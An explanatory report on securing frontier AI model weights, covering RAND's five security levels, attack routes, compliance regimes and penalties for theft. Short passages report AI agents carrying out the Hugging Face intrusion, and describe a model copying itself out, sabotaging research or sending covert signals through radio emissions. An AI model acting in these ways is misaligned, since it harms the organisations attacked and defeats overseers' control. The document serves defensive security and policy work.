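# Protecting AI Model Weights by Security Standards, Monitoring and Retaliation Against Theft

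## Model weights, the threat of theft, and the proposal to punish it

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and predicts the next word or word fragment. The weights start out more or less random. Training gradually adjusts them, using a vast quantity of text, until the predictions become useful, and then the developer freezes the weights. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can then run the model.

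Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, therefore own something that can be stolen. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who writes on the risks of AI, sketched a system in which developers would have to meet security standards, outsiders would check that they do, and anyone who tried to steal a model would risk retaliation. The system would not depend on perfect security. (Karnofsky disclosed that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, a frontier developer.) How much it could achieve depends first on what a thief gains from a copy of a model.

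### What a copy gives, and what it lacks

According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, a model's weights are a single computer file, and having access to that file is functionally equivalent to having trained the model, without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

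The file of weights is so valuable because it is the product of all the spending on a model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government could respond to AI-related threats, quotes analysts at RAND, an American research institute, on what goes into the weights: computing power, collected and processed data, and refinements to the algorithms. A thief gets the result without paying for each of these, as a rival starting from nothing would have to. The RAND analysts are more careful than *Certified Safe*, claiming only that in some cases a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it.

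The caution seems right, because a thief needs more than the weights to use a model fully. Running a frontier model takes specialised chips, far fewer than training does but more than most thieves own, and serving it to many users takes more again. The weights also come without the "scaffolding", the software that feeds the model documents, lets it run code and keeps it going on long tasks. Karnofsky thought it pretty likely that a thief would have to rebuild big parts of this, along with the developer's usage procedures and working environment, to get the full benefit. Without the know-how of the people who trained the model, the thief also cannot easily produce a successor, so the copy becomes outdated as the developer improves its own models. All this hampers a criminal gang, which lacks nearly everything except the file, much more than a rival laboratory that already has its own chips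 and engineers.

A thief benefits from leaving some of the developer's safeguards behind. A developer that runs a model on its own machines can screen what users ask and what the model answers, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this when a thief runs the model elsewhere. Stolen weights do retain the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but that training is fragile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, cites a series of studies in which researchers got round a model's safeguards with simple modifications to the model. The report also warns that stolen weights may lack any mitigations. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy.

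Stealing weights is different from distillation, although people call both stealing. In distillation, someone sends a model a large number of questions through its public service, collects the answers, and trains a second model to answer in the same way. The second model picks up some of the first one's behaviour but has its own weights. Because nobody takes the first model's weights, guarding them does not prevent distillation. The American accusations of 2026 against Chinese developers concern distillation.

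### Who would steal weights, and by what route

Criminals would steal weights to resell them or hold them for ransom, and competitors would steal them to avoid the cost of training. An insider might act for criminals, a competitor or a foreign government, or out of conviction. For most writers on the subject, states are the main worry. *Certified Safe* treats theft by a well-resourced actor such as a foreign state as the most worrying possibility, and *AI Emergency Preparedness* works through a scenario in which a state seeking superpower status steals a highly powerful model from an American developer. States have the patience and skill for a long operation, and some also have the chips and engineers to use what they steal.

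In *What AI companies can do today to help*, Karnofsky divides AI developers into cautious ones, who take seriously the danger that a powerful system might pursue goals nobody intended, and incautious ones, who want to deploy for their own gain. He fears that an incautious developer will steal a model from a cautious one and rush ahead with it, so on this view the thief's carelessness matters more than its nationality.

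Attackers can steal model weights by the usual methods of espionage. They can break in over the network, often with a legitimate employee's password or access key. An employee or contractor can copy the file. Attackers can also come in through a supplier whose machines or software the developer relies on, or get physical access to the hardware. A developer cannot lock the weights away, because the model earns money only while many machines hold its weights in memory, and the developer's own researchers need to work with them. Karnofsky says that protecting data and code against a well-resourced espionage effort is extremely difficult, and expects that adequate protection could take years to build and go well beyond what a company would normally buy. RAND has since sorted attackers and the matching defences into five security levels.

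### The public record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. A case that comes close occurred in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs and adapts AI models for more than 10,000 business customers but is not a frontier developer.

Early that month, intruders used internal Fireworks credentials to get into a number of customer accounts. The company at first reported no evidence that they had reached customers' models, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. On 9 November it revised this, saying the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). "Secrets" here are the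 digital keys that let people and programs into a system. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a report by 杨 (2026) for the Chinese technology site DoNews, gives the last item as "unfinished model weights".

A second intrusion came through a supplier. On 23 October, attackers hit an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day they used it to reach the company's development machines, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Fireworks is itself a supplier, so its customers were affected too. Uber lost the driver's licence details of thousands of drivers through a compromise at a service provider, which TechRadar identifies as Fireworks.

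The case is weak evidence of weight theft. Saying that the breach "affected" an incomplete model doesn't establish whether the intruders copied it or only gained access to it, and a customer's half-trained model is far less capable than a frontier system. The intruders also seem to have been after something else. Fireworks links the attacks to "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to a language model and resell it at the company's expense. Investigators at Google, whom Greig cites, have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and a total of $1 million at some organisations. This fits the point about computing power, because a hijacked account includes the chips needed to run a model, while a thief with only the weights would have to find them elsewhere. Weights may therefore be of rather little value to ordinary criminals, at least for now.

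The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for public download, also involved no confirmed theft of weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. The intruder was of a new kind, an autonomous system of AI agents that carried out the attack from end to end. OpenAI later found that the agents were probably its own. The usual list of thieves may need to include AI agents, and it is not obvious what punishing one would mean.

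Even so, the lack of confirmed public cases of weight theft is not reassuring. A skilled thief may leave no trace, a state does not announce its successes, and a developer that discovers a theft may prefer to keep quiet. There may be no confirmed cases because the defences are good, because nobody has tried very hard yet, or because someone has succeeded unnoticed. Anyone designing a punishment for weight theft therefore has no confirmed public case to learn from.

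### From a monitoring agency to retaliation

Karnofsky's proposal grew out of a scenario he published in 2022. He imagined a company, "Magma", that expects to build transformative AI (roughly, AI powerful enough to remake society) within a year, and has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. He also imagined an International AI Agency, a name modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed body. The agency tracks every major AI project, encourages good security, and tries to censure or shut down dangerous projects. It can reward careful companies with endorsements that help them recruit staff or obtain chips. It can recommend penalties for companies that fail to comply with audits, or impose them if it has the legal power. If someone is about to deploy a catastrophic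 system, it can urge governments to stop them by any means necessary, including cyberattack and the credible threat of military force.

In this scenario, theft is a reason for Magma to guard its weights, and the penalties fall on AI projects that take too few precautions. The 2023 essay also proposed threatening thieves with punishment. Karnofsky gave this reply to people who think protecting an AI system from theft is hopeless:

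Imperfect security can still be useful. He thought it likely feasible to make the theft of a finished, powerful system at least difficult and unreliable, even for a state, and he saw plenty of plausible futures in which an attempt takes months or more. That may be enough, because a careful developer with a lead of several months could put its first roughly human-level systems to work on huge amounts of alignment research (research into making AI systems do what people intend) and on convincing demonstrations of the dangers. Serious security also makes it hard to steal weights without much risk of getting caught, and "a standards-and-monitoring regime could include provisions for retaliating against theft attempts". A successful thief would also lack the scaffolding and know-how, which makes the stolen weights less valuable.

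The claim about months is open to some doubt, because an intruder who is already in the developer's network can do the slow work while the model is still in training and copy the file the day it is ready. In that case, the delay gives the developer almost no lead. Months of difficulty give the developer months of lead only if the defenders can remove intruders and make them start again, or if the slow part is moving the file itself. The developer must then use the lead well, and Karnofsky admits that it is hard to get a reliable signal of whether a company's leadership would.

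Retaliation is the least argued part of the proposal. He gives it half a sentence and does not say who would retaliate, on what evidence or how severely. The surrounding passages give some idea of what he had in mind. Standards would begin as voluntary commitments by a few leading companies, others would feel pressure to join, and governments would later copy the rules into law. The United States, perhaps with others, might then enforce them abroad through anything from threats of sanctions to cyberwarfare. His model in *What AI companies can do today to help* is the way the US watches, without permission, for signs that other states are developing nuclear weapons. But these measures are aimed at people who *build* dangerous systems, and he does not argue separately for using them against people who steal one. He also concedes that early standards would be "squishy". A developer could choose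 a lenient auditor, and one that abandoned the standard would only have to disclose that it had done so. A regime that loose could hardly retaliate against a foreign intelligence service.

### Denial and punishment

Karnofsky combines deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment. The terms come from deterrence theory, which developed around nuclear weapons. Deterrence by denial discourages an attempt by making success unlikely or difficult, as a strong safe does, and security standards for developers are of this kind. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty afterwards, such as a prison sentence. A regime can do this through a retaliation provision, which sets out in advance how it will punish a theft or an attempt.

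Punishment cannot replace security, because defenders need to notice a theft before anyone can be punished for it, and they rely on the same access controls and alarms that slow a thief down. Security also works against thieves who are never identified, while the threat of punishment deters only those who have something to lose and believe it will be carried out. Specifying the penalty in advance might make the threat more believable, but would reduce flexibility. The agency Karnofsky imagined in 2022 mostly kept that flexibility. He assumed that it would not follow a formula of the type "if this happens, we do that", and would rely on the influence its recommendations had with governments, though he allowed that the US Congress might authorise the executive in advance to act on them.

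A penalty in such a regime can fall on developers who neglect security or on whoever tries to steal the weights. *Certified Safe* contains a strict version of the first, in which the government withholds approval before training starts unless the developer has reasonably demonstrated safety, and argues that this would also protect against theft. This sanction can apply without any theft, and it falls on a known company whose records can be inspected, whereas a thief may be abroad, hidden, or a government. Penalizing developers strengthens denial by making theft harder, but only sanctions on thieves are deterrence by punishment in the proper sense. Penalizing developers can also weaken that deterrence, because a developer that expects a fine after a break-in has a reason to conceal it, which would spare the thief from retaliation.

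## The security standards developers would have to meet

Karnofsky's regime needs an agreed measure of developers' security. The usual scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) wrote after interviewing 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier developers. (RAND thanks Karnofsky, among others, for help with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking.) The report sorts attacks into five classes and describes a level of security to match each. RAND offers the levels as a rough guide for security teams and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a regulator who wrote one into law would be going beyond RAND's intended use.

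### Five classes of attack

RAND sorts attackers' operations into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), based on the staff, time, money and existing access behind each one. The same state can therefore mount operations in different classes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five classes to the protection of the research ideas behind a model.

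| Class | Typical attacker | Staff | Time | Budget (up to) | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hacker | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, industrial spies, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with good access | Several months | $1 million | SL3 |
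| OC4 | State-backed group on a standard operation | 100 people | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | A leading state on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

Operations in the top two classes, OC4 and OC5, also have advantages that money can't easily buy, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they prioritise most.

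The definition of SL5 is also weaker than those of the lower levels. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the matching class of operations, but for SL5 it says only that one could plausibly claim the system would thwart most of them. A developer could therefore do everything on the SL5 list and still have its weights stolen.

### The routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 methods of attack on a model's weights, in nine groups. Four groups are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using someone else's credentials, breaking the access controls, and bypassing them (through a forgotten copy of the file, for example). The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, difficult access to data or networks (wiretaps, for example), physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired. The list includes methods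 as extreme as armed break-in and military takeover. It also includes distillation, because RAND is concerned with mimicry of a model as well as copying of its weights.

A route made the list if it had a documented real case, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases without public evidence. Some routes are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The attackers who breached LastPass, a password-manager company, started with an employee's personal computer, which had a media program missing a security patch released more than two years earlier.

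The experts scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker against an average technology company. They judged eight of the 38 routes probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company could therefore keep criminals out for years with no defence against those eight. RAND also thinks its scores may be too low, because many of the national-security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

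In practice, a developer's worst gap determines its security level, because strength against one group of attack routes does not make up for weakness against another. For example, better software security will not stop an engineer from taking a bribe.

### The measures that matter most

RAND recommends that developers start by reducing the number of copies of their weights. At SL2, the weights stay on servers, never on personal devices, and the developer tracks every copy on its network. Most other protections depend on this. Citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Both models leaked through people outside the company to whom the developer had given the weights, not through break-ins, which shows the risk of letting many people hold copies.

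The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND proposes easing this conflict with a hardened interface, a small program that lets people send prompts to a model or run training jobs on it but makes illegitimate copying hard. Most people who work with a model need only those operations and don't need to read the weight file itself. The program should contain as little code as possible, since any extra line could introduce a flaw. The interface also limits an outside attacker who steals an employee's password, because the attacker can do only what the employee could.

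RAND treats insiders as one of the biggest risks for a developer at SL2, because the measures at that level are not designed to stop them. At SL3 it asks for an insider-threat programme, monitoring of everyone who interacts with the weights, and approval by more than one person for sensitive operations. SL4 adds occasional integrity tests of employees and the vetting of investors. Outside testing also becomes stricter at each level. SL2 requires external reviews, while SL3 requires an elite outside team that can see the design and the code. SL4 requires testers with experience of intelligence agencies, as well as trial attempts to extract the weights.

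RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing should come next. Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever controls the computer can then read them. With confidential computing, the weights stay encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the processor. Before receiving them, the processor must use a key built in by the manufacturer to prove that it is genuine and is running approved software.

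In mid-2024 RAND judged this technology feasible in the near term but not ready for production. Anthropic has since published a design for "confidential inference" with the security firm Pattern Labs, which it describes as one component of its effort to protect its weights. More work is evidently needed. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders what mattered most in AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for holding weights ranked eighth. Several of these writers disclose a commercial interest in the subject. Three work for Irregular, the new name of Pattern Labs, which sells security testing and audits to frontier developers, and one of the three also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report. The field is small, so agreement within it is weaker evidence than the number of publications might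 suggest.

### One model at SL3 and at SL5

RAND outlines what a developer would have to change to move a model from SL3 to SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) fills in much of the detail. It is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from frontier developers, and it concentrates on the measures that take longest to prepare.

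At SL3, developers can keep the model in a data centre that is guarded or locked at all times, where staff regularly check for intruders and planted devices. At SL5, they must keep it on a network with no outside connections, in rooms that follow the US government's building rules for handling secret intelligence. The rooms have no windows unless safety codes require them, and their walls block radio signals. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stop anyone from following a colleague in. The machines that hold the weights form a "weight enclave", a further isolated network that must fit within a single facility.

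**People.** An SL3 developer limits who can reach the weights and watches for suspicious behaviour. Under the SL5 draft, the developer assigns every job to one of five sensitivity tiers. People in the top tier fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, attend interviews, repeat the screening every 13 months, and accept restrictions on what they do after they leave. Two authorised people must be present in the secure rooms at all times, and anyone below the top tier needs an escort. Thiergart and colleagues concede that a private employer may be unable to vet people well enough without government help, and they are unsure how much monitoring California and Illinois law would permit.

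**Hardware.** RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. From SL4 upwards, it no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. The SL5 draft calls for AI chips that can block access by the computer they are plugged into, encrypt what they send to one another, and resist physical tampering. Current chips do not meet this standard. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for part of their isolation, and commercial designs are not built to withstand physical attacks. A subtler gap is that an attacker who cannot run their own program can still leak data by combining approved operations in a certain order. Chip-makers need years to add such features, so a developer that wants them has to ask while the chip is still being designed.

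**Daily work.** At SL3, researchers access the weights through the approved interface and know that the weights are monitored, but much of their job stays the same. At SL5, nobody can write and run code interactively on a machine that holds the weights, because all code must first be tested and cryptographically signed. Staff work without wireless devices, cameras or video calls. Data from outside is held in a separate area for screening. The draft also caps how much data can leave an enclave, so large transfers between sites have to travel on encrypted disks. This could rule out training a model across several sites, at least as developers do it now. As a speculative alternative, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might synchronise once a day by moving disks between them.

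The SL5 network has no publicly accessible parts, so a developer following the draft could use the model for its own research but could not offer it as an ordinary online service. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer that is close to automating AI research and might earn more from using its best model than from selling access to it. Giving up those sales would be a very large sacrifice for a company that depends on subscriptions.

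RAND describes the burden of each step mostly in words rather than figures. Many organisations already do much of what SL1 and SL2 require. The effort rises significantly after that, and SL4 demands considerably more compromises on productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Some SL5 measures may take years. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. To do this, they would have to build the rooms and order the chips long before they know whether they will need them. Weights are easier to protect than research ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that ideas can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so guarding them at the upper levels restricts daily work more broadly.

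### What regulators and developers have adopted

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop. The goal must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers, and take account of what the model can do. This comes close to SL3, the middle of RAND's scale, though a more dangerous model could require stronger security.

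Developers made similar commitments of their own in 2025. In May, Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 to protect against non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders, a standard slightly below SL3. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers directly to RAND's levels and recommends higher ones for models with more dangerous abilities. The companies set these targets themselves and can revise them.

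In July, the US standards agency NIST published a public draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which covers threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security, and makes basic recommendations. A law firm's briefing on the draft, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, encourages companies to comment so that the final version leaves them enough flexibility. An earlier gap analysis, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), starts from the more demanding premise that sites that train frontier models are a distinct class of infrastructure, whose likely attackers include capable states and sophisticated insiders.

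The little independent evidence on actual practice is discouraging. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an undated think-tank study, finds that the data centres now being built are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers, and notes that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper. Someone who worked on the SL5 draft says in *Security*, an undated talk, that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The speaker expects this to become rarer, but a frontier developer that still allows it does not meet SL2, regardless of the commitments in its framework.

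### When software does the attacking

RAND classifies attackers by the number of people, weeks and dollars behind an attack, but AI agents change how these three relate. The agents that broke into Hugging Face do not fit any class in the table above, because they had no staff and could run around the clock.

Much of the difference between OC2 and OC3 is labour. An OC2 operation has one capable person for several weeks, while an OC3 operation has ten experienced professionals for several months. If agents can supply the labour, someone with an OC2 budget may be able to run something close to an OC3 operation. Agents help less with what sets states apart, such as legal cover, taps on communications, and access built up over decades, and they can't easily enter a building. SL2 will therefore probably fail against low-budget attackers well before SL5 does. Agents may still narrow the gap between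 states and other attackers, though, because part of a state's advantage is a stock of software flaws that nobody else has found, and finding flaws also takes labour.

RAND warned in 2024 that its scores reflected what was feasible then and might change substantially. A developer could keep every SL3 measure in place and still become less secure, because more people can now mount an OC3 attack. A rule that specifies which attackers a developer must stop, and requires new tests as attackers improve, should stay effective longer than a fixed list of measures.

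The model itself may also be the attacker. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out, or to sabotage research, as a kind of insider threat. Background checks and exit agreements are no use against it. The paper expects the defences against states to cover much of this danger, but its first draft of the standards has no measures specifically for it. It does consider that an advanced model might send covert messages by varying its machine's radio emissions, which the shielding around the racks would help to block. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked studying AI attacks on the systems that host it among the ten most cost-effective priorities. They also rated AI that writes more secure code as one of the most important, so AI's abilities may help defenders too.

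### Whether research can continue at SL5

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presented a design for SL5 facilities that developers could build today with proven technology. This design covers a much narrower task, because its data centres only run already trained models, with limited connectivity, fixed software and few people allowed in. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A research laboratory, where people change the code all day, can't work under those restrictions.

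The remaining dispute is over research and training. Thiergart and colleagues assume that much of this work doesn't need direct access to the weights. In their design, models can write and run experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, under looser rules than those in the enclave. But their own open questions include whether suitable chips will arrive in time and whether anyone can reliably screen incoming data for hidden attacks. RAND's experts disagreed even more widely. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. At the upper levels, they disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture.

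The optimists have a plausible design, but it is only a version 0.1 on paper, a long way from training a frontier model inside such a facility. A developer that accepted these restrictions alone could also fall behind its rivals, so even a willing company has a reason to wait until a regime binds the others.

Karnofsky would reply that a developer can make do with less than SL5 if thieves also face punishment. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues give some support for a larger role for punishment, since they ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first in importance, ahead of every technical measure. RAND's classes also help show how much less security might be enough. Against a developer at SL3, a leading state can use any of the 100 or more standard operations it can run each year, and it loses little if one fails. Against SL4, it probably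 has to use one of its few top-priority operations. The threatened penalty then adds to a loss the state already feels, so the argument for combining security with punishment is much stronger at SL4 than at SL3.

RAND's evidence also raises two problems for this reply. States have already paid for most of their tools and can reuse them, so even an elaborate attack may cost them little extra. And most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, by which time a stolen model would be obsolete and a penalty would come too late to limit the damage. A developer that stops short of SL5 and relies on punishment can perhaps save money on shielded rooms and special chips, but it will need very good logs and alarms.

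## Checking that developers comply, and penalising those that do not

A developer can say that it logs every access to its weights, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it does. Regulators of hospitals, reactors and defence contractors face the same problem. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared the systems that American agencies and trade bodies have built to deal with this problem in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They count seven such regimes, though their table lists eight: chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, health care, payment cards, cloud services, and two for contractors who handle classified or defence information. They also reviewed the literature and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025.

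Few of the people they interviewed worked at an AI developer, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk during the change of administration. There is also little public data on how secure the regulated companies are, so the study cannot show which regime gives the best security. It is more useful on how regimes break down. (Gifts from Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy paid for part of the work. RAND says its donors have no influence on findings.)

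According to Mitch and colleagues, a regime of this kind has four elements, and it works less well when any of them is weak:

- **Institutional capacity** is the legal authority, staff and expertise of whoever runs the regime, which may be a government agency, an industry body or a mixture.
- **Security requirements** tell companies what to do. A prescriptive rule specifies the measure, such as a fence. An outcome-based rule specifies the result, such as keeping intruders away from the chemicals, which suits a university laboratory on an open campus better. A risk-informed rule asks more of companies that could do more harm.
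- **Compliance verification** covers audits, inspections, automated scans, required reports and companies' own signed statements.
- **Enforcement** means fines, the loss of a licence or contract, and bad publicity.

### Hospitals, defence contractors and chemical plants

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects patients' records at more than a million American health-care providers, insurers and related organisations. In its early years the health department relied mainly on the organisations' own assessments, and rarely audited anyone without a complaint or a breach. When it began to audit a sample, it found widespread non-compliance, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. Between 2010 and 2023 the number of investigators fell by 30%, while incidents and complaints rose substantially. At one point there were as few as 60 investigators,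 or one for over 16,000 organisations.

The Pentagon made a similar mistake with defence contractors, who had more secrets to protect from foreign spies, by letting them attest to their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. In 2019 auditors checked a sample and found contractors that did not use multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and protected sensitive defence information poorly. Many contractors now have to pass an independent assessment to win a contract. This is probably the most instructive case for AI, because the contractors faced some of the same state attackers as AI developers and had agreed by contract to keep them out.

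The chemical regime was better designed. It applied only to sites with dangerous quantities of high-risk chemicals, set 18 outcomes for them to achieve, and had officials review each site's security plan. Yet the Department of Homeland Security did not update its cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years. In 2023 the regime's legal authority expired, so the agency in charge could no longer enforce it.

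An AI regulator would have a large advantage over the health department because there are so few frontier developers. Sixty inspectors would be a generous staff, but it would be hard to find sixty who understand the subject. Unskilled checking can be worse than none. In the payment-card industry, for example, some approved scanning tools missed known flaws, so merchants with serious weaknesses received certificates.

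### A developer's path through a government regime

Mitch and colleagues sketch three regimes for AI. The strictest is a hypothetical law called SAFE-AI, under which Congress would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into a regulator with a five-member board. The center is a Commerce Department office that now tests models by agreement with their developers.

The developer first registers its model through a secure portal and assesses how much computing went into training, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). This total determines the model's risk tier, which is high above 10²⁶ operations, medium between 10²³ and 10²⁶, and low below 10²³. Computing power is a rough measure of danger, but a regulator can use it before anyone knows what the model can do.

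A high-risk developer then examines its own weaknesses, including those in its staff practices and suppliers, and writes a security plan. The plan must cover a list of fixed controls, which could correspond to SL3, and show how the developer will achieve outcomes such as preventing sophisticated state attackers from reaching the weights. These outcomes correspond to SL3 and SL4, so even this regime does not require SL5.

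The regulator reviews the plan and sends inspectors to check whether the developer follows it. They visit the buildings, interview security staff, engineers and executives, and follow a training run through its stages. Government hackers from the National Security Agency or the cybersecurity agency CISA attack the developer's systems to test its defences. Both agencies already do this free of charge for defence contractors. Between visits, the developer submits network scans and a quarterly report with figures such as how long it takes to notice an intrusion.

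If inspectors find that staff share a password to a server holding the weights, the developer gets a corrective action plan, with perhaps 30 days to fix a critical failure or 90 for a moderate one, and a monthly video call to check on progress. There is no further penalty if it fixes the problem. Otherwise, fines start at $100,000 for moderate violations such as missing documents, and run from $500,000 to $10 million for repeated failure to put core controls in place. For systemic failures or wilful negligence, they start at $10 million, plus, say, $5 million a day. The regulator can also name the developer publicly and halt training or deployment until it complies.

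The proposal caps total fines at a share of annual revenue, for example 2%. A developer with revenue of $20 billion could pay up to $400 million, reaching the cap after 78 days of daily charges. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the cap is $10 million, so the opening fine for a critical violation reaches it and the daily charges add nothing. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell would have a cap near zero. Only the power to halt training would matter for such a company, and a regulator may hesitate to take so drastic a step. In the regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied, overseers used penalties sparingly and mostly gave companies time to fix violations.

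### Three lighter approaches

The federal government could instead make security a condition of selling AI to its agencies. An independent assessor would test the developer, and an expanded version of the government's cloud-security programme would grant or withdraw authorisation. At the highest level, for models that handle secret intelligence, developers would need the equivalent of SL5, which is more than SAFE-AI requires of any developer. But a developer could decline the work, or take only work that requires a lower level of security.

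It would also close a gap in the approval of cloud services. Agencies can already use some frontier models through approved services, but the approval does not require the developer to apply the full set of controls to the systems on which it builds the models, even though those systems also hold the weights.

Under industry certification, developers would set up a consortium, write their own standards, hire accredited auditors and publish a list of who passes. A developer that failed would lose its certificate. Mitch and colleagues doubt that losing it would be much of a threat, because they think the industry-led regimes for electricity and payment cards depend on powers that a government has authorised. That is clearly true of electricity, but less clearly true of payment cards, since banks and card networks can use their contracts to charge or drop a careless merchant. Cloud companies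 and insurers could perhaps do something similar to an uncertified AI developer, if they saw a reason to.

The fourth possibility is for developers to regulate themselves, with government help such as threat intelligence and staff vetting. Much of the industry's part is already in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published a policy on the dangers of their most advanced models. But the policies differ in the security standards they follow.

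Mitch and colleagues rate the four approaches like this:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the judgements of informed people rather than measurements. Elsewhere, the same report rates the burden of certification as "moderate". The high rating for government standards also assumes a regulator with enough skilled staff, which the health department never had. Developers may follow rules with more conviction if they helped to write them, while a law can encourage them to tick boxes. Still, the ranking on compliance seems right for the threat of state espionage, because the harm from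 a stolen model falls mostly on other people and a developer's own interest in security will not lead it to spend enough.

It is uncertain whether any legislature would pass a law as strict as SAFE-AI. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, questioned 24 American experts over three rounds in early 2025 about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures, and found limited optimism about their feasibility. Some of that pessimism is out of date, because California, New York and Illinois have since passed AI laws, but these are much milder than SAFE-AI.

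### What the law now requires

| Rule | Does it cover weights? | Who checks? | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, through a duty to secure the most capable models and their physical infrastructure | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights | Attorney General, with no required audit | $1 million per violation |
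| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Attorney General, with no required audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | Outside auditor every year from 2028, and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Not among its four commitments | Outside auditor or evaluator | None |

The European Union's AI Act has the strongest penalties of the five. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also impose fines. The maximum for a company with turnover of $20 billion is $600 million, 50% more than under SAFE-AI's suggested cap. The Commission's powers centre on documents and access to the model, so they are less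 suited to checking locks, guards and staff vetting. The Act governs models that companies place on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own research.

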